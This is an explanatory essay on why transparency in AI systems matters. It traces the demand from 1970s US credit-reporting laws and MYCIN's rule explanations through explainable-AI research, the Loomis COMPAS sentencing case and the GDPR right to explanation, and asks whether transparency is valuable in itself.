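# Why transparency in AI systems matters: how the demand arose, and whether transparency is valuable in itself

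## What transparency means and what makes something valuable in itself

Transparency in artificial intelligence means that information about an AI system, or about those who build and use it, is available to people with an interest in it. A bank customer who wants to know why a scoring program turned down a loan is asking for transparency, and so is a regulator who wants to see the results of a company's safety tests. Laws now require some of this disclosure, and AI developers volunteer some more. Most people who argue for transparency point to its results, saying that it exposes errors or keeps powerful organisations honest. Others think that an institution owes people its reasons even when no result follows, or that nobody can rightfully hold power over people while hiding how they use it. These views often agree in practice, but they differ when transparency is expensive or when the person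 who receives the information can do nothing with it.

Suppose someone applies to two lenders for the same loan, to buy a van. Both lenders use an AI scoring model to assess the application. Both refuse, and both are right to, because the applicant could not have kept up the payments. The first lender explains that payments on existing debts already take more than half the applicant's income, which is the true reason for its refusal. The second says only that it cannot offer a loan. This difference has no later effect. Before either letter arrives, the applicant has accepted a job that comes with a van, and will never want to borrow again. There are no mistakes to find or grounds for appeal, and no law requires either lender to say more than it did. The applicant reads both letters with indifference and throws them away.

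Has the second lender done anything worse than the first? We can call this the same-outcomes test. We compare two cases with the same consequences, one transparent and one opaque, to see whether they differ in value. If they don't, that is some evidence that transparency matters only for what it brings about. If they do, the hard part is explaining what makes the difference.

### Transparency, disclosure and explanation

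The word "transparent" is incomplete by itself, a little like "near". Anyone who calls a system transparent should be ready to say what the information is about, who can get it, and in what form.

The information may concern a single decision, as in the first lender's letter. It may also concern the model behind the decision, such as which facts about applicants it takes in and how often it errs, or the organisation, such as whose data it used to train the model and what its own tests found. Being open about one of these does little to guarantee openness about the others. A lender could publish its entire scoring formula without telling any rejected applicant which figure led to the rejection, or give every applicant an honest reason while keeping the formula secret.

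Transparency also has different audiences. The applicant is the decision-subject, the person the decision concerns, and the lender is the decision-maker. Regulators, researchers, journalists and the general public want information too, and what serves one audience may be useless to another. An engineer can learn a good deal from a file of a model's numerical weights, but most loan applicants can learn nothing from it.

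Transparency takes two main forms, disclosure and explanation. Disclosure is making facts, documents or test results available, whether or not anyone understands them. An explanation tells its audience, in terms they can understand, why a system or institution reached a decision. A lender that sends an applicant four hundred pages of technical documentation has disclosed a lot but has not explained its decision. The first lender gave an explanation in a single sentence about debts, which disclosed almost nothing about the model. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a study of secrecy in democratic politics, that mandatory disclosure is rarely enough to make power intelligible, because someone still has to interpret the material. Explanations can also mislead. If the model's decision had really depended on the applicant's postcode, a letter about debts would have been clear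 and plausible but false. A good explanation has to be both intelligible and true, which is harder to achieve when the model is more complicated.

Opacity is the lack of such information. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning, the technique by which programs derive their rules from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The first is secrecy, as when a lender hides its formula from competitors or from applicants who might game it. The second is the audience's lack of technical literacy. If the lender published its source code, an applicant who cannot read code would still not understand the decision. The third is the scale and workings of learned models themselves. Burrell gives the example of a small neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that recognises handwritten digits. A person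 describing how to spot an 8 would probably mention its loops. The network does not divide the task into steps of that sort, so even an expert with full access to its insides does not find an account that a person could follow.

Each source needs its own remedy. A court can order a firm to hand over a formula, and an expert can explain code to people who do not read it, but neither measure produces reasons where nobody has any. The source also affects how to judge the second lender. If it knew why it refused and kept quiet, the complaint is about its silence. If its model is so complex that its own staff could not say why, it had no explanation to give, and any complaint must be about its earlier decision to use such a model on people at all.

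### Useful, good in itself, or part of something good

In his Tanner Lectures, the legal philosopher Raz (2002) defined things as having merely instrumental value when all their value comes from what they bring about, are likely to bring about or may help someone to bring about. Food and shelter are among his examples. We can trace this kind of value to its source by repeatedly asking why something is good. Giving loan applicants reasons for a decision is good because they can then spot mistakes in their records. Spotting mistakes is good because fewer people lose loans they could have repaid, and we can ask why that is good too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) contains a similar argument about helping people in need. The questions have to stop at something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything further. That thing has intrinsic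 value, which means it is good for its own sake.

The accounting scholar David Heald has held that transparency has only instrumental value. If so, nobody should miss it when something else achieves the same end more efficiently. For example, if automatic audits caught lenders' mistakes faster and more cheaply than letters to applicants do, someone who holds this view could consistently drop the letters without regret.

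Philosophers have never agreed on which things are intrinsically good. Hurka's survey in *Value Theory* (2014) begins with the shortest list, hedonism, on which only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad. A hedonist would see no difference in value between the two lenders, because the applicant and everyone else felt the same about both letters. Most philosophers have wanted a longer list. William Frankena's, from 1973, includes knowledge, understanding, friendship, freedom and the just distribution of goods, along with much else. Transparency is not on his list, though it is closely related to knowledge and understanding. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations are intrinsically valuable as well as useful.

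A thing can also matter because it is part of something valuable. James (2022), writing about the value of nature, calls this constitutive value. It is easy to confuse with usefulness, since in both cases the thing matters because of its relation to something else. But a useful thing matters as a cause, and another cause with the same effect can replace it, whereas a whole cannot exist without its necessary parts. A part may still be worth little on its own. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that the awareness of a beautiful object is very good, although the awareness and the object are each worth little by themselves.

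A criminal trial shows how one thing can have all these kinds of value at once. In a fair trial, the accused hears the evidence and can answer it. This is useful because the accused often knows a fact that exposes a witness's mistake. It is also part of what a fair trial is. A judge who convicts a guilty person after reading the file in private has reached the right verdict but has not held a fair trial, and greater accuracy would not change that. Someone might add that treating the accused as a person who can answer back is good for its own sake. Similarly, a friend's honesty helps with making plans and is part of the friendship, and many people would value it apart from either.

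A defender of intrinsic value can accept that transparency is also useful. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) allows that a thing can have several kinds of value in any combination. The dispute is over whether transparency is merely useful. Both sides can accept evidence that explanations help applicants correct their records, but no amount of such evidence can show that transparency is valuable only because it is useful.

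### Two distinctions that look like one

"Intrinsic" has a second meaning, which can confuse this discussion. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, the ones it has independently of its relations to anything else. On that view, being good for its own sake and being good through its internal properties alone are the same. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published in 1983) separates them. It distinguishes ends from means, or what is good for its own sake from what is good for the sake of something else. It also distinguishes things that have their value in themselves from things whose value comes from another source. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. People may value it for its own sake, yet it has that value because of the part pans play in human lives, which is a fact about its relations to other things.

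Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept the conclusion but reject Korsgaard's argument for it. They object that the "source" of a thing's value could mean either the features that make it good or whatever gives those features their standing. In chess, for example, a move is legal because of the position on the board, but human convention makes such positions count. Similarly, human desires might confer value on a thing entirely for its internal features, and its value would then rest on those features. They prefer examples in which the good-making feature is itself a relation. A wilderness may be valuable because no human has touched it, and Princess Diana's dress because Diana owned it. A perfect replica of the dress would lack the feature for which people prize the original.

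They consider the objection that the dress may be only a means to feeling connected with Diana. They answer that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress, even if it isn't what people value the dress for. That seems right, but it leaves open whether people who prize the dress are making a mistake. W. D. Ross, an Oxford contemporary of Moore's, would have objected on different grounds. He held that only facts have intrinsic value, so any such value would belong to the fact that the pan plays its role, not to the pan itself.

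Transparency is a relation, since it consists in information about something being available to someone. If "intrinsic" meant "through internal properties alone", the first lender's letter could not have intrinsic value, because without the applicant it is only a sheet of paper with a sentence about debts on it. The instrumentalist would then be right by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps "intrinsic" as the traditional word for what is good for its own sake, and leaves open whether such value depends on internal properties. The word has that sense from here on. Adopting Ross's terms doesn't change the question, because we can still ask whether the fact that the applicant received a reason is good for its own sake.

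Langton also distinguishes valuing a thing for its own sake from the thing's having value for its own sake. A miser, for example, loves money for itself, but is wrong to do so. A survey in which people say they want explanations, even useless ones, would therefore show what people value, but it would take a further argument to show that they are right to value it.

### What the same-outcomes test can show

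The test derives from one of Moore's. He proposed finding out whether something is intrinsically good by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether it would still be good. Transparency cannot be tested this way, because it requires someone to inform and something to inform them about. The two-lenders case instead keeps the rest of the world in place and holds the outcomes fixed.

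Holding them fixed means matching what the letters could have done as well as what they did. On Raz's definition, a thing can have instrumental value because of what it was likely to do or could have done, as a smoke alarm does in a house that never burns. If the applicant might have needed the reasons, the first lender's letter was a sensible precaution, and preferring it is not evidence of intrinsic value. The applicant takes the new job before the letters arrive to rule out that possibility.

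A harder problem is that the applicant who reads the first letter learns something that the second letter doesn't contain. If that knowledge counts as an outcome, the two cases were not quite alike, and anyone who considers knowledge an intrinsic good, as Frankena did, can prefer the first lender while valuing its letter only as a means. A stricter version of the case removes this difference by supposing that both letters are thrown away unopened. Some people will then no longer see anything wrong with the second lender, which suggests that they cared about the applicant's understanding. Others will still think the first lender behaved better, and they seem to care about the act of giving reasons, regardless of its effects.

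"Worse" is ambiguous too. Korsgaard distinguishes the rightness of actions and institutions from the goodness of objects and states of affairs. Someone could hold that the second lender's silence made the world no worse, but that the lender still failed in a duty to the applicant. People who think one person can owe another reasons will want to keep these two judgements separate, but consequentialists, who judge an action only by whether its consequences are better than those of the alternatives, will not.

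Even a firm judgment about the two lenders would settle only part of the question. If the second lender did do worse, transparency is not merely instrumental, but it could be good either for its own sake or as part of something else that is good, such as treating a customer with respect. If neither lender did worse, the same might not be true of a court or a tax office. If openness is valuable as a necessary part of legitimate government, an example about private loans would not show that value.

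People may not be able to do what the test requires, which is to accept the stated outcomes of an imaginary case. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues checked this in seven studies with 968 participants, reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*. Even when the researchers said explicitly that an action would have a particular result, participants' intuitions about what would really happen overrode the statement. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song ran two experiments with versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. Participants held different beliefs about how likely the outcomes were in the two versions, and those beliefs were correlated with their moral choices. Perhaps people accept a stipulation more readily when no lives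 depend on it, as with the van loan. But in ordinary life an institution that will not give its reasons often has something to hide. A reader who finds the second lender worse may therefore be thinking of a real lender, with real errors and prejudices behind its silence, and reacting to consequences that the case excludes.

The opposite error is also possible. The applicant in the story shrugs, and a reader might think this releases the lender from its obligation, as a creditor can forgive a debt. That reader would see nothing wrong with the lender's silence but could still believe that lenders owe applicants reasons. It helps to imagine an applicant who minds not knowing but can do nothing with the answer, although the applicant's annoyance is then a consequence that has to be counted. A better safeguard is not to trust the reaction alone. Someone who thinks the second lender did worse should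 be able to explain what it did wrong without mentioning anything that might happen next.

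## How credit applicants and doctors came to be promised reasons

In the 1960s, Americans turned down by a lender or insurer often had no way to find out why. Credit bureaus, which collect information about people's debts and sell it to lenders, held files on more than 110 million people by the end of the decade. According to a Senate report, they issued over 97 million credit reports in 1967. Some of what investigators collected was gossip. *U.S. moves to curb prying*, a newspaper article of July 1971, describes two women who applied for an insurance policy. The firm Retail Credit spoke to their neighbours and reported "severe criticism of the morals of both women", although none of the neighbours claimed to have seen anything. The insurer refused the policy, and the women had no chance to learn why.

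Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Senate's hearings, published as *Fair credit reporting* (1969), concerned a bill to help consumers protect themselves against "arbitrary, erroneous, and malicious credit information". According to a Federal Reserve memo, the House version aimed to make reports accurate, up to date and relevant, to restrict them to people with a legitimate need, and to give the people they describe an opportunity to correct errors. The act's statement of purpose, now in the U.S. Code, adds fairness and the consumer's right to privacy. Privacy may well matter apart from its results, but it is a reason to keep a file away from other people. The act let people see their own files mainly to make those files more accurate.

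The act gave people access to their files. A lender that refused credit because of a bureau's report had to say so and name the bureau, but it did not have to say what in the report had counted against the applicant. Leonor Sullivan, who had introduced the House bill, complained in 1975 that many people went to the bureau and found nothing adverse in their records. Her complaint is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file on the bill that closed this gap.

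### The duty to give specific reasons

The pressure for that bill came from a campaign against discrimination. In 1972 a national commission held hearings on how lenders treated women, especially married women. Two years later Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibited discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. In a House committee, Sullivan proposed requiring lenders to give reasons, but the proposal failed on an 18–18 tie and the House passed its bill without it. The Senate's version included the duty but required only a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies, which negotiators from the two chambers changed to "the specific reasons".

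The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* require U.S. lenders to tell applicants their decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. Applicants are entitled to a statement of reasons if the lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, revoking it, or offering substantially less than the applicant asked for. The lender can either send the statement automatically or notify applicants of their right to request it. Applicants then have sixty days to ask for the statement, and the lender has thirty days to supply it. A lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. The duty remains in force, in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Scope of prohibition*. In the United States, the second lender's bare refusal of the van loan would be illegal unless the lender also told the applicant how to ask for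 the reasons.

A credit score alone is not a sufficient reason. Large lenders were already using scoring systems in the mid-1970s. A typical system gave an applicant points for eight to twelve characteristics, based on how well earlier customers with similar characteristics had paid. These systems had some predictive power. At one large retailer, customers in the lowest band of scores had about 10 per cent of their balances two to eight months overdue, compared with about 2 per cent in the highest band. Some senators objected that scoring meant judging applicants by other people's records, but most of the committee thought a carefully built system was fairer than a loan officer's impressions.

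Regulation B, the rule that puts the act into practice, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot just cite internal policy or say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". An applicant who is told only that they scored 205 points and needed 220 cannot tell whether to correct a record, pay off a debt or wait a year, or whether the lender counted something it should have ignored. The reasons must also be the real ones. Under an appendix to Regulation B, a lender cannot tick the nearest item on a printed form if that item is inaccurate. If it accepts references from banks but disregards those from finance companies, it should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

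A lender can explain a refusal in a few words. The Senate committee expected lenders to use a short checklist, and it printed sample letters that it called "not necessarily ideal". One has boxes for length of employment, time in residence, income and too many other debts. In another, the lender tells the applicant that it found nothing adverse but that they have lived at their present address for too short a time, and invites them to apply again later.

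The committee's report also explains what the drafters hoped to achieve. They thought lenders who knew they would have to explain a decision would be less likely to base it on improper grounds. Applicants would learn where their credit was weak, and those refused because of wrong or missing information could put it right. The committee thought lenders would benefit too. Some that already gave reasons voluntarily had found that applicants came back with fuller information, which led to profitable loans. A memo from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare added that reasons would make the 1970 act more useful, since people who know why they were refused know what to look for in their files. All of these benefits come either after the applicant receives the letter or from the lender knowing it will have to write one.

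President Ford's signing statement hints at another view. It says that a person whom a lender refuses "is entitled to know of the reasons", and doesn't mention any use for them. This is weak evidence, because Ford was describing the bill, and a legislature can create an entitlement purely for the good it will do. The committee's treatment of costs is more revealing. Consumer representatives wanted written reasons in every case, and lenders said this would be expensive. The committee chose to require reasons only on request because it thought this would be enough to bring the benefits it wanted, which is how people reason about a means. Someone who thinks that lenders owe every applicant reasons could still accept the compromise, though, because an applicant who doesn't ask may be choosing to go without them.

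The bill's critics also objected to its likely effects. Senator Jesse Helms said that no survey had shown consumers to be dissatisfied, and that the paperwork would drive small shops out of the credit business and leave it to large firms. Senator Jake Garn expected consumers to end up paying for the notices. The department replied in a memo that the extra cost would be negligible, since nearly all the lenders concerned already had to send notices under the 1970 act. This reply is not fully convincing, because lenders owed the earlier notice only when a bureau's report had contributed to the refusal, and naming a bureau takes less work than identifying the principal reasons for a decision.

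### Personal records

Similar worries, that computerised files could harm the people they described, led to broader proposals. The same department set up an advisory committee, which in 1973 published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee proposed a code of fair practice for anyone who keeps records about individuals. Under the code, no record-keeping system should exist in secret. People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it, and to correct it. They should also be able to stop an organisation from using their information for a new purpose without their consent.

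The right to correct a record serves accuracy, as in the credit laws. But the committee also thought that people should have a say in what organisations record about them and how they use it. Someone could reasonably want that even if their file had no mistakes. On this view, transparency matters because people can't take part in decisions about a record they don't know exists. Transparency is then either a means to having a say or part of having one, and the code fits both readings equally well.

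France went further in its data protection act of January 1978. Lanna (2026), in *France*, a survey of the country's rules on automated administrative decisions, identifies this act as the first source of standards for public algorithms. Lanna says it grew out of a wish to stop public authorities from combining their separate files. Article 2 of the original act covered decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour. Courts could not use an automated profile of the person as a basis for such decisions, and public authorities and private firms could not use one as the sole basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning (*les raisonnements*) used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them.

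The French right was broader than the American ones because the word *raisonnements* extended it to reasoning as well as information, and because it was not limited to credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covered the information that went into a decision, and the 1976 amendments covered the reasons for one kind of refusal. The French act also linked knowing the information and reasoning to contesting them, which suggests a practical purpose, since it is hard to contest reasoning without seeing it.

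The restriction in Article 2 is harder to explain as a way to prevent mistakes, because it applied however accurate the profile was. A more natural explanation is the belief that a person should not be judged by a machine alone. That belief concerns how institutions should treat people, but it does not require transparency, since an official who decided personally and gave no reasons would have complied with Article 2. Both ideas passed into the European Union's 1995 data protection directive and, in altered form, into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that replaced it.

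### A program that could cite its rules

Under these laws, the explanation goes to the person the decision concerns. Computer scientists who built medical programs in the same years wanted explanations for the doctor who had to decide whether to take a program's advice.

MYCIN was developed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It was an expert system, a program that works from rules supplied by human experts. Under one of its rules, if an organism was round and "gram-negative" (meaning that it did not retain a standard laboratory stain), there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*.

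MYCIN's explanations began as a way for programmers to find faults in the program. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account from within the project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule MYCIN was currently using. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that doctors would also find the rule useful if it appeared in English instead of code. Then in 1973 an MIT researcher named Gorry, whose group had built a program to advise on kidney failure, published an essay that strongly influenced them. Gorry argued that experts could use and improve a program directly only if it could explain its steps in terms they understood. Over the next two years explanation became a major part of the project.

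Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example of MYCIN explaining its questions. MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, which it has already established is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Citing rule 37, it adds that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN cites rule 3 and replies that the category will help to identify the organism.

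The command HOW works in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites rule 27, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2. When the doctor asks how MYCIN got the result of the stain, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it recorded each consultation as a tree. Every goal, such as identifying the organism, had branches for the rules the program tried, and a rule that needed another fact created a new goal below it. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The program built its rules from about sixty basic components, each with an English template, so it could translate any rule into English automatically. The explanations were faithful because they showed the same rules that produced the advice.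 The network in Burrell's example, which recognises handwritten digits, has no such rules to show.

But an accurate report of a rule may leave out why anyone should believe it. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a dangerous infection for which MYCIN recommended two antibiotics together. The rule produced the right advice but didn't include the fact that the drugs reinforce each other, which an expert would know but a student would not. The sample letters to credit applicants have the same limitation. A lender can use them to tell an applicant truthfully that they have lived too short a time at one address, without explaining why that makes them a worse risk. A lender that relied on statistics might not know why.

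Wallis and Shortliffe's remedy was a prototype that stored chains of causes and adjusted its explanations to the user. A user with little expertise who asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones is told that it raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone and the rise of calcium in the urine.

Wallis and Shortliffe also list four functions of explanations. Developers can use them to examine the program's reasoning when errors arise while building it. Explanations also assure users that the reasoning is logical, which makes users more likely to accept the program. They may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate, and they can teach users about areas they do not know well. All four functions are instrumental, since each is an effect on someone. A good record in clinical trials might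 reassure doctors more than any display of rules. An explanation must be true to help developers find errors or to teach users, but a false one can still persuade if it is convincing. Wallis and Shortliffe insist that explanations must adequately represent the program's reasoning, but a developer who cared only about acceptance would have little reason to agree.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives a similar list of five reasons, but adds that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do and so must understand why a program's recommendation is appropriate. This may be a point about safety, since doctors who understand advice are better able to reject bad advice. It may also mean that a doctor who follows a program blindly has failed in a duty even if the patient recovers. The chapter does not specify which. Either way, the duty to understand is the doctor's, and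 neither list mentions explaining anything to the patient.

### What the doctors asked for

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 doctors about what they wanted from programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. The doctors rated fifteen statements about what such a program should be able to do, from -2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

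The ability to explain decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, followed by being portable and available at any time, at 1.14. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" ranked second to last, at -0.45, and the idea that a program should become the standard for acceptable medical practice ranked last, at -0.80. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

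The ratings do not establish that doctors valued explanation above accuracy. The statement about diagnosis asked for perfection, and a doctor who thinks that nobody gets every diagnosis right would disagree with it even while caring a great deal about accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe likewise advised designers that doctors do not expect a program to be right every time, and will accept one that performs as well as a human expert if it can also explain itself. To learn which doctors valued more, the survey would have had to make them choose, for example between a program that is right 95 per cent of the time but gives no reasons and one that is right 85 per cent of the time and explains itself. None of the fifteen statements posed such a choice. The doctors also disagreed with one another much more about the diagnosis statement than about explanation, so its average is a weaker guide to what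 a typical doctor thought.

The survey also did not ask why the doctors wanted explanations. The reason may have been practical, which would explain both ratings. A doctor who expects a program to sometimes be wrong needs a way to tell when it is, and looking at its reasoning is an obvious one. (Later experiments tested whether this works.) But a doctor who felt unable to take responsibility for advice without understanding it would have given the same ratings.

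These doctors may also be unrepresentative. More than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and only 41 per cent of the other doctors who received the questionnaire returned it. It seems safer to rely on Teach and Shortliffe's footnote, where they say they cannot generalise with certainty to the national medical community, than on their recommendations, where they see no reason why a national survey would give markedly different results.

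The result was stable within the sample. Doctors with different backgrounds made similar demands, and 29 researchers who were not doctors also put explanation first, at 1.78. When half of the course's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, they demanded more of the programs overall, but the order of importance had not changed. The results suggest that these doctors wanted explanations more than anything else on the list, although the list did not include being right as often as a good human colleague.

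## How machine learning and powerful developers widened the demand

MYCIN could cite its rules because people had written them, but from about 2012 the most successful AI programs had rules that nobody had written. To build a neural network that predicts which borrowers will repay, developers supply the records of many past borrowers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its predictions fit the records. Nobody writes a rule that heavy debts are a bad sign. As with Burrell's digit-reading network, even the developers usually can't translate the resulting arithmetic into a reason, such as "too many other debts", and be confident that it is the true one.

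The credit and data laws of the 1970s rested on the assumption that decision-makers knew their reasons and could disclose them. With machine-learning models, someone had to work out the reasons before anyone could disclose them. Meanwhile, courts were starting to use secret scores in matters more serious than loans. Later, a few companies built models so capable that even people who had never applied to those companies for anything wanted to know how the models worked internally.

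### Finding reasons in a learned model

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. An intelligence analyst who gets a warning from a learned model has to decide whether to act on it, much as a doctor had to with MYCIN. DARPA wanted models that were nearly as accurate as the best available but that users could understand and trust to the right degree. Trusting a system to the right degree is now often called appropriate reliance, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

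The research ran from 2017 to 2021 and took several approaches. Some teams changed how networks learn so that parts of a network would correspond to features a person could name. Others used simpler kinds of model that people can read directly. A third approach was to leave the complicated model alone and build a simple one to imitate it. For a loan model, this might mean feeding in thousands of slightly altered applications, recording which changes turned a refusal into an approval, and fitting a short rule to the results.

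The imitation method works on almost any model, including one that its owner keeps secret. But the explanation describes the imitation, which may reach the same answers as the original in a different way. A lender that relies on an imitation could therefore unknowingly give an applicant a false reason for its decision.

This kind of opacity may not be permanent. Most researchers who study the insides of networks have thought that each of a network's units, or neurons, mixes several unrelated concepts, so looking at one reveals little. Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in *Returning to the Neuron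 Basis for Interpretability* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These results suggest that some of the opacity is a gap in knowledge that research can close. They do not yet explain particular outputs. A single output depends on many neurons acting together, and someone would still have to work out which of them mattered and put the result in terms a loan applicant could follow. If that becomes affordable, though, a lender will find it harder to say that it has no explanation to give, because it will have chosen not to look for one.

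### A secret score at a sentencing

Many of the scores that people objected to in these years were opaque simply because a company owned the formula. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program designed by the company Northpointe to help prison and probation officers manage offenders. It estimates the risk that someone will offend again by comparing them with people who have similar histories.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to attempting to flee a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included three COMPAS scores, all in the high-risk range on a scale from one to ten. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them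 in confinement.

Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on 13 July 2016 in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. His main argument about secrecy was that he could not check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe treats the way it weighs the factors as a trade secret. Defendants in the United States have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. Loomis cited a case in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence lawyers had not seen.

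The court thought the comparison imperfect. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions about his past with the answers, including that police had arrested him twelve times, and he could correct any that were wrong. He could also argue from other evidence that the scores were too high. These checks were limited because Loomis could find out whether COMPAS had the right number of arrests, but not how much twelve arrests had added to his score or whether they should have. A defence expert pointed out that the judge did not know this either, or even whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

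The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any report that includes the scores must carry written warnings, including that the company has invoked its ownership of COMPAS to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors, and that nobody had yet completed a study validating the program on Wisconsin's population.

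The formula stayed secret, but judges had to be warned that it was. The court expected the warnings to help them decide how much weight to give a score. The warning about secrecy is a reason for caution, but a judge cannot tell from it whether a particular score is likely to be too high or too low.

The court also warned about race, citing an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of some 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The analysis found that black defendants were far more likely than white ones to receive a wrongly high score. Northpointe disputes it. The journalists didn't need the formula, only people's scores and a record of who had gone on to offend again. Such data can reveal a pattern of errors across thousands of cases, but Loomis could not have used it to find out whether his own score was wrong.

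The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That may not be true, since a judge defending a sentence has an obvious motive to say so. If it is true, the secrecy changed nothing for Loomis, and his case is close to a real version of the two lenders. Someone could still object that a court cited, as a ground for refusing probation, a number that nobody in the courtroom could explain. That objection doesn't depend on the number being wrong, and the court did not have to answer it, because Loomis had argued that secrecy stopped him from checking accuracy.

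All seven justices agreed on the result. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the program's developer has said he did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

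### Europe's right to an explanation

The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016, three months before the Loomis judgment, and the regulation has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still contest the decision, give their point of view and demand that a human step in. Under Article 15, anyone can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

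Neither article mentions a right to explanation, a person's right to know why an institution made a particular decision about them. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they don't create rights by themselves.

Scholars disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman thought in a 2016 paper that it would in effect do so. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that legislators had left explanation out of the safeguards listed in Article 22, and that "the logic involved" meant how a system works in general. On their reading, a lender could comply by announcing that its model considers income, debts and length of residence,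 without telling any applicant which of these led to a refusal. Selbst and Powles answered in the same year that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, and that a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know the reasons for it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to add nothing to this, and lost in 2019.

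CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the firm had provided nothing new. When she challenged the city's refusal, the Vienna court noticed that the information she had received gave her a very good credit standing, although she had been denied the contract because an assessment judged her unable to pay €10 a month. The firm had apparently described something other than the assessment that led to the denial.

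The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should hand over its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result, but that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy it. The firm had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she could understand, however complex the process was.

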